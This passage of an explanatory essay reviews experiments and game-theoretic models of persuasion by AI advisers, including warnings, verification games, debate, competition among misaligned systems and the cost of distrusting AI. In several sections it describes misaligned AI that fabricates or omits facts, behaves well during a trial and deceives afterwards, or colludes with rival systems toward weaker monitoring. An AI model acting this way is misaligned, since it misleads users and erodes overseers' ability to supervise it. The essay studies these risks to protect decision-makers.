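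Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave listeners much fuller information. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was campaigning for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group without any notice. A prominent label saying the speaker was an AI left the effect unchanged, at 13.1 points. The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of every group could tell it was an AI anyway.

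A third group read the chatbot's actual instructions, so they knew which policy it would argue for, that it would rely on facts and evidence, and that it had been told not to mention its aim. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, half as much as without the notice. They also argued back more, at least mentally, but were not significantly angrier.

That group knew nearly everything the credibility argument requires an audience to know, and the chatbot still kept half of its influence. Some of this influence may be reasonable. People learn nothing from the recommendation of a canvasser who would argue for any policy on request, but the canvasser may still cite good evidence, and people can weigh that evidence without trusting the canvasser.

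The participants' knowledge also fell short of common knowledge, because the chatbot could not tell which group it was talking to. Theory suggests the chatbot's ignorance should help the listener, as the engineer's ignorance helped the council that secretly knew of his bias. A system that knew its audience had been warned could adapt. In the bookshop, where the labels were part of the set-up, the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

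### Why some warnings worked better than others

A warning can reduce an AI's persuasiveness without saying which way the system leans. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. On its own, it reduced persuasion by 46%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. This conflicts with the comparison between the directed and undirected warnings about ChatGPT, which suggests that people need to know which way a system leans.

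| What listeners learned beforehand | Experiment | Reduction in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| That the speaker was an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None |
| That AI may be biased despite its designers' efforts | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2%, not significant |
| That the chatbot would promote some books, which carried labels | Salvi and colleagues | 14%, not significant |
| That the AI's training data favoured the opposing party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
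| The same, plus the chief executive's political ties | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |
| That AI can have motives and be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
| The AI's aim and its instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. In two of the political experiments, the AI argued against opinions people already held, and people with firm opinions tend to give slightly milder answers when asked a second time. No warning could prevent that shift, so warnings may reduce persuasion by more than the table shows.

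Among the political experiments, the warnings that mentioned a purpose worked best. The undirected warning about ChatGPT described a flaw that its makers were trying to fix, which is a reason to double-check facts but hardly one to suspect the speaker. Orchinik and Rand told people that the system might be trying to change their minds. The direction in which it was pushing them would then have been obvious from its first few messages, which may be why stating it in advance added nothing. Someone taking a misaligned AI's advice on how to reorganise a department would get no such clue, so the result does not show that stating the direction is unimportant in general.

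Hostility towards the other party could explain why the warnings about ChatGPT's politics worked. The extra arguing fits this, since people defend their side when they think an opponent is speaking. But the larger reductions came from warnings that named no party, so a warning doesn't have to link the AI to an opposing party to work. Doing so may be one way to make a conflict of interest vivid. Sponsorship makes a conflict look mild, because a shop can want to sell a particular book without wishing the reader any harm.

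People in the political experiments also had opinions before the conversation began, and could probably recall some reasons for them to use against the AI's arguments. Buyers choosing among five unfamiliar books had little to go on except the chatbot's descriptions, and knowing that one book was sponsored did not tell them which of the other four was best. None of the experiments varied people's prior knowledge separately, so this explanation remains a guess. The bookshop result is also imprecise enough that the true effect of its warning could be as large as the 28% in the strongest ChatGPT condition.

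Low stakes might explain why the book buyers bothered so little. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the stakes using questions about small visual details in films, which the AI nearly always got wrong. In one of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. On average, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was involved, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without access to the AI got 27% or 28% right. The money made people more careful, but not nearly enough to undo the harm from the bad advice.

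Ten cents is a small sum, and these participants weren't warned about the AI. Stakes also can't explain why the political warnings worked better than the bookshop's, because people risked nothing by changing their answers on an opinion scale.

A different weakness of opinion scales is that they may overstate what an AI can get people to do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real-money donation decision with either a chatbot or another person. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more convincing, but donated about the same amount whichever adviser they had, and about the same as people who had no advice. The bookshop experiment recorded actual choices and still found a large effect, so how far people's choices differ from their stated opinions probably depends on how much they care about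 the decision.

### When the listener knows the bias and follows the advice anyway

Discounting works only if a listener who knows the speaker's bias can correct for it. The flood council could, because it needed a single figure and knew which way the engineer would distort it. Much expert advice can't be corrected this way. For example, a patient may know that a surgeon likes to operate but be unable to work out which other treatment would be best.

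Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to such cases and found an equilibrium in which a sender with a known bias gets exactly the outcome it would choose if it made the decision itself.

In one of their examples, an AI recommends setting 12 on a machine, and its operators know that this setting gives the result the AI likes best but a loss of 1 for them. They also know that either 13 or 14 is perfect, with equal probability, and that any setting other than 12 and the perfect one would lose them 10,000. Guessing between 13 and 14 would lose them 5,000 on average, so they accept 12. The AI has no reason to mislead them, because they do what it wants when it is frank.

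In the main model, the options form a continuous range and the sender knows the effect of every one. For example, suppose a factory runs 10 degrees too hot. Each step of a dial cools it by 1 degree on average but adds 6 to the variance of the result. The operators know only the average effect and the variance, and their loss is the square of the temperature error. The sender is an AI adviser that knows what every position of the dial does and wants the factory to run 2 degrees too hot. It recommends the first position that achieves this.

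The operators know that they will end up 2 degrees too hot, for a loss of 4. They also know that every earlier position is worse for them, because the AI would have recommended an earlier one if it had reached 2 degrees. If they go x steps further, the expected error falls to 2 − x but the variance rises by 6x, so their average loss is

(2 − x)² + 6x = 4 + 2x + x²,

which is more than 4 for any x above zero. They therefore follow the advice exactly, and are glad to have it. Without the AI, the best they could do would be to turn the dial seven steps, for an average loss of 51.

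If the dial were more predictable, with a variance of 2 per step, the AI would lose this power. The average loss after x further steps would be 4 − 2x + x², which is lowest, at 3, when x = 1, so the operators would go one step past the recommendation. The AI would expect this and recommend an earlier position, and its precise advice would stop being credible, as the engineer's did. On a dial with no upper limit, the operators follow the advice only if the bias is no larger than the variance per step divided by twice the average improvement per step. The largest such bias is 3 degrees for the first dial and 1 degree for the more predictable one.

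A shorter dial can give the AI more power. It may have no position that brings the temperature down to the one the AI prefers, in which case the AI recommends the coolest position, which is also the best for the operators. They can't tell whether the recommended position gives the AI's preferred temperature or is just the coolest available, and in the second case any change would make things worse. Aybas and Callander proved that this uncertainty can sustain a bias above the 3-degree limit if the dial is short enough.

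The result depends on how much more the sender knows than the listener. In another of Aybas and Callander's examples, the perfect setting could lie on either side of the recommended one, at the same distance. The listener accepts the recommendation only if the two sides are exactly equally likely. A sender with a whole range of private knowledge does not depend on such a coincidence. Babbling also remains possible, but Aybas and Callander argue for the equilibrium that favours the sender because, by a standard test, the sender could use plain language to move the listener away from any other outcome.

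In the model, the sender can also get its favourite outcome only if that outcome is better for the listener than leaving things alone. An AI that wanted the factory to run 12 degrees too hot could not get its way, however erratic the dial, because the operators could leave the factory running 10 degrees too hot. If the factory were already running 20 degrees too hot, a preference for 12 would no longer prevent the AI from getting its way.

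## What can protect listeners who do not know the speaker's interests

The researchers who wrote the warnings in those experiments knew the AI's goal. When misalignment is concealed, nobody knows enough to write such a warning. Listeners who do not know the AI's goal can still check what it tells them, consult a rival adviser, or ignore the AI altogether, but they need other knowledge to do so.

### Checking claims before acting

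The manager in the earlier example gained 1 from carrying out a good plan and lost 4 from carrying out a bad one, and a misaligned system called every plan good. Suppose the manager can give up 0.2 to find out for certain whether a plan is good before carrying it out. The table shows the manager's average gain per plan.

| Chance that the system is honest | Follow the advice | Check every "good" | Ignore the advice |
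|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0% | −1.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

Checking earns the manager at least 0.30 whatever kind of system it has, so the manager does not need to estimate the system's honesty. Skipping the check is better only if the manager is about 95% sure that the system is honest.

If a misaligned system might instead call every plan bad, the manager has to check those answers too, and gains 0.30 in every row, the same as from checking every plan without asking the AI. Someone who checks everything benefits from an AI only if it comes up with plans that are hard to find but easy to check.

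Listeners can often check only some of a speaker's claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models this situation as a game. In one version, the seller of a used car knows 12 facts about it, such as how complete the service record is and whether the cabin smells, each scored from 0 to 4. The buyer can check six of these facts but gets only two to four checks, with a penalty for each. The seller chooses which facts to state, with a small penalty for each, and adds a short sales pitch. The buyer then estimates all 12 scores. The buyer wants the estimates to be accurate, while the seller wants some to be accurate and the others to be as high as possible. If a reliable check contradicts any of the seller's claims, the seller loses its whole reward for that round.

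Five language models played both roles in this and similar games. To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pair of models. Without any checks, the sender lied much more, both about the facts that had been checkable (fabrication) and about the rest (exaggeration). When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, fabrication largely stopped, but the sender left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks and least accurate without any.

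Omission is a particular problem for a listener who doesn't know the sender's interests. A buyer who knows that the seller wants a high score can treat silence as a sign of a low one, much as Mezzetti's council did with vague figures. The receivers in this game could do that because both sides knew from the rules which scores the sender wanted to be high. The experiment therefore shows how checking changes a sender's behaviour, but not how well it protects a listener who doesn't know the sender's aims. Making checks easier may not solve the problem either. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a model in which a sender tells the public less when verification is easier.

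A receiver's score was roughly its accuracy minus a penalty for checking, and the penalty made a large difference. In the 12-fact games, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate, at 0.83, but checking lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 1.03 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.28. GPT-4.1-mini therefore averaged −0.20, while GPT-5-mini averaged 0.56.

Mahmud and colleagues then gave Grok 4.1 Fast guidance based on which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent. Its average score rose by 0.8% in games with 12 facts and 6.5% in games with 24, because it chose checks better rather than detecting more lies. In the larger games, it spent almost 19% less on checks and was no less accurate.

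Listeners who can check only a few of a speaker's claims can learn more by making their checks unpredictable. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification*, showed that a listener who can verify only one of several facts can in many cases learn all of them by choosing at random which one to verify. This can work if a good impression on one point is worth less to a speaker that already makes a good impression on the others, but not if it is worth more. The speaker also has to lose something when the listener catches it lying, and a misaligned AI that cares about a single decision may not mind losing its users' trust afterwards. Random checks are also likely to miss lies on rare topics.

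### Rivals who point out what to check

Suppose a plan rests on 50 claims, one of which is false. Five random checks have a 10% chance of finding it. But a rival adviser who knows the facts and wants the manager to reject the plan will point to the false claim, and then one check is enough.

Lipman and Seppi (1995) showed in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* that a listener can reach full and correct conclusions while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies, and that the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little. The listener does have to know that the speakers' preferences conflict. When they do, any mistaken conclusion harms one of the speakers, who then has a reason to correct it.

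Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition among interested parties does not generally protect a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, even when the parties' information is verifiable. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Experiments suggest that debate between AI systems can help people judge claims more accurately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims after hearing either one AI adviser or two AIs arguing opposite sides. The correlation between their final judgements and the truth was 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after a single adviser. The experimenters had assigned the opposing sides, so the judges did not have to find advisers who really disagreed. Debate may help less when another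 AI does the judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models did not benefit as people did.

### Competition between misaligned systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked whether rivalry could give users nearly everything a perfectly aligned AI would, even if every available AI is misaligned. They assume that some weighted mix of the AIs' interests comes close to the user's. If Uᵢ is what AI number i gains from a given action in a given state of the world, and u is what the user gains, there must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

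w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

is always within ε of u. In equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI, under further conditions that vary between their results.

In one example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every AI prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, the biases towards sponsors cancel out, and the average of the AIs' interests matches the doctor's.

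A trial shows how competition can bring out the truth. A judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and gains 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The prosecutor gains 2 from convicting a guilty defendant, 1 from convicting an innocent one and nothing from an acquittal. The defence lawyer gains 2 from acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 from acquitting a guilty one and nothing from a conviction. Whatever the verdict, the two lawyers' gains add up to the judge's. Both lawyers know the truth, and each commits in advance to a rule for what to say. The table extends Collina and colleagues' example and gives the average gains.

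| What the lawyers reveal | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| What each would reveal as the only adviser | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| The truth | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the judge always convicts. In the middle row, the prosecutor still reveals nothing, while the defence lawyer says "innocent" of every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. On hearing "innocent", the judge is exactly 50% sure of guilt and acquits. The judge gains nothing from the advice, despite hearing from two advisers with opposite leanings.

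The situations in the top and middle rows don't last if the lawyers respond to each other, because either lawyer can bring about the bottom row alone by committing to tell the truth. The defence lawyer would gain from doing so in the top row, and the prosecutor would in the middle row. More generally, because the lawyers' gains add up to the judge's, a disclosure that helps the judge must help at least one lawyer. Collina and colleagues' proof uses the same reasoning for any number of AIs.

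If both advisers are prosecutors, each gains 1.67 when they stay silent and 1.33 when the truth comes out, so neither speaks and the judge convicts every innocent defendant. Adding ten more prosecutors would make no difference. The flood engineers show the same contrast. If one wants to spend 0.1 too much and the other 0.1 too little, a mix of their interests matches the council's exactly, but if one wants to spend 0.1 too much and the other 0.3 too much, every mix favours overspending.

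Collusion is harder when the lawyers' interests are opposed. Returning from the bottom row to the middle one would lose the prosecutor 0.67 and gain the defence lawyer only 0.33, so the defence lawyer could not offer enough to make it worthwhile. But advisers could collude if they shared an interest that the user did not have, or could reward each other with something outside the decision. Two medical AIs might expose each other's exaggerations about drugs and still agree that hospitals should monitor AI less. If misaligned systems tend to seek the same means to their different ends, their advice is most likely to be biased in the same direction on questions about their own power.

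Research on AI agents that set prices offers some evidence on whether using different models would prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing a patient agent with a different kind of agent weakened collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not. It is unknown whether advisers would behave like price-setters.

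### What the user has to know

Collina and colleagues proved three main results, and in none of them does the user need to know what any particular AI wants.

In the first, the user talks to every AI. She has to know how likely each state of the world is and how each AI would reply at any point in any conversation, and she has to draw the right conclusions. A perfectly aligned AI must also be able to lead her to exactly the best action.

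The second result lets the user behave more simply. At every stage she honestly states how good each option looks to her, and at the end she usually, but not always, picks the one that looks best. An aligned AI would only need to give her a rough idea of each option's value. She still needs the same knowledge to interpret the replies, and the guarantee is very loose for conversations of realistic length. With two options, guaranteeing with 95% probability that her estimates are within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 120 trillion rounds of conversation by the formula. That is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might do far better.

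In the third result, the user evaluates all the AIs and then relies only on the one that serves her best. She needs to know how well she would do with each, which an organisation could try to measure in a trial period. But the trial has to resemble later use, because an AI that recognised the trial, or misled users only on a subject the trial didn't cover, could be chosen and then deceive them. Collina and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that the user can predict her average result with each AI over all future cases.

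The user also relies on some mix of the AIs' interests matching her own. Collina and colleagues list how to test this in real markets as an open question. They suggest it could hold if developers all aim at the user's interests and miss in random directions, because the errors would then tend to cancel. By their formula, 254 independently trained AIs would be enough for a choice between two actions in two possible states, with an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, but only a handful of companies build the leading models.

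Models from different companies may not make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models do so more often, even across companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters removes about 15% of the squared error at a correlation of 0.77, but 53% at 0.2. These studies measured mistakes, not aims, but similar training could produce similar aims too.

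Collina and colleagues' own tests of the assumption were more encouraging. They gave one model 100 differently worded prompts and compared its ratings with a target. The best weighted mix of these ratings had 52% less error than the best single prompt for ethical judgements and 71% less for films. But a simple average of the film ratings was worse than the best single prompt, so a user who averages the answers of several AIs may do worse than one who picks a good AI.

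The results also depend on each AI committing to a way of answering before the conversation starts. Collina and colleagues argue that this assumption fits today's models, whose weights stay fixed after release, but may fit less well as systems start to remember and adapt. Commitment can help even without competition. The flood engineer with a known bias of 0.3 can convey nothing through cheap talk, but would choose to commit to complete honesty, which would cut the engineer's average loss from 0.173 to 0.09.

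Without commitment, opposed advisers help less. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan modeled a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. They found that a second expert never helps if both lean the same way and always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, the decision-maker does not learn everything unless the experts can answer each other. In an earlier version, they also found that consulting two extremists is of no value, which is discouraging if the AIs are severely misaligned.

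### The price of blanket distrust

A listener who ignores an AI does not need to know its interests. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) calculated how much such a listener could be giving up if the AI is misaligned.

In Yachbes and Tardos's model, a user guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions and gains 1 for each correct guess. The AI will see all the answers, and it wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. Before seeing them, it commits to a rule for what it will reveal. The user knows this rule and how likely each set of answers is. The AI picks the rule that is best for itself, and if several are tied, Yachbes and Tardos consider the one that is best for the user.

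Suppose there are 100 unrelated questions, each with a 30% chance that the answer is "yes". Without advice, the user guesses "no" every time and gets 70 right on average. The AI's best rule is to say "yes" whenever the answer is "yes" and in three sevenths of the other cases. On average, it says "yes" 60 times and is right 30 of those times, which is just enough for the user to go along with it. The user still gets 70 right on average, 30 after hearing "yes" and 40 after hearing "no", and would do just as well by ignoring this AI.

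Yachbes and Tardos proved that the AI's advice never helps when the questions are independent. It can help when the answers are related, because the AI may then be unable to mislead the user about one question without revealing something about another. In an example with six related questions, the advice raises the average number of correct guesses from 3.1 to 3.9. For any set of questions, the user gets at most 1.5 times as many right as without advice. A user who ignores the AI therefore loses at most a third of the correct guesses they could have made with its advice.

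Blanket distrust does much more harm when the AI is honest. Ignoring an honest AI leaves the user with 70 correct answers instead of 100. But believing a misaligned AI could leave the user with only 30, because the AI could say "yes" every time. Ignoring the AI therefore loses 30 correct answers if it is honest and gains 40 if it is misaligned and the user would otherwise have believed it. If the user can only believe the AI or ignore it, they should ignore it when the chance that it is honest is below 57%.

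This threshold depends on the question, so distrusting an AI on every subject is rarely the best policy. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating every kind of problem to an AI requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds can be rational even if the AI is moderately misaligned, provided it is sufficiently better informed than the user or can do more.

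### Three decisions compared

The stakes are lower for a routine question, such as whether a formula will work in a spreadsheet. If the manager's plan were this minor, with a gain of 1 from a good plan and a loss of only 1 from a bad one, following the advice would never lose anything on average, however little the manager trusted the system. A check that again took 0.2 off the payoff would be worthwhile only if the chance that the system was honest were below 75%. A second AI takes almost no effort to ask, but may well repeat the first one's mistake. Distrusting every answer is the worst choice here, because it gives up useful answers to avoid small losses.

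When people can check a costly decision in advance, such as buying a factory machine, checking is the best protection. If the manager's original stakes were ten times higher and the check still cost 0.2, the manager would need to be about 99.5% sure of the AI's honesty to skip it. A rival supplier's AI could also help by pointing out faults in the recommendation, and the manager could test each alleged fault without knowing either AI's interests. A manager who ignored both AIs would be protected from a bad recommendation but would also lose the benefit of a good one.

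The hardest case is a one-time decision whose outcome nobody can observe, such as whether a reorganisation will leave an AI system with enough supervision. The operators can check facts the AI cites, but not its forecast. A trial period won't include the decision itself, and rival AIs consulted as a check may share an interest in weaker supervision. The operators could limit what the AI knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much information to give an AI that may be fully aligned or fully misaligned before a one-time decision, such as which patients to treat. More information lets an aligned AI do more good and a misaligned one do more harm.

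Ignoring the AI makes most sense for decisions that require the operators to be very confident, because even a small chance of misalignment is then a good reason not to rely on what it says. But ignoring it protects them only if the AI did not shape what they already believed and if leaving things as they are is reasonably safe.
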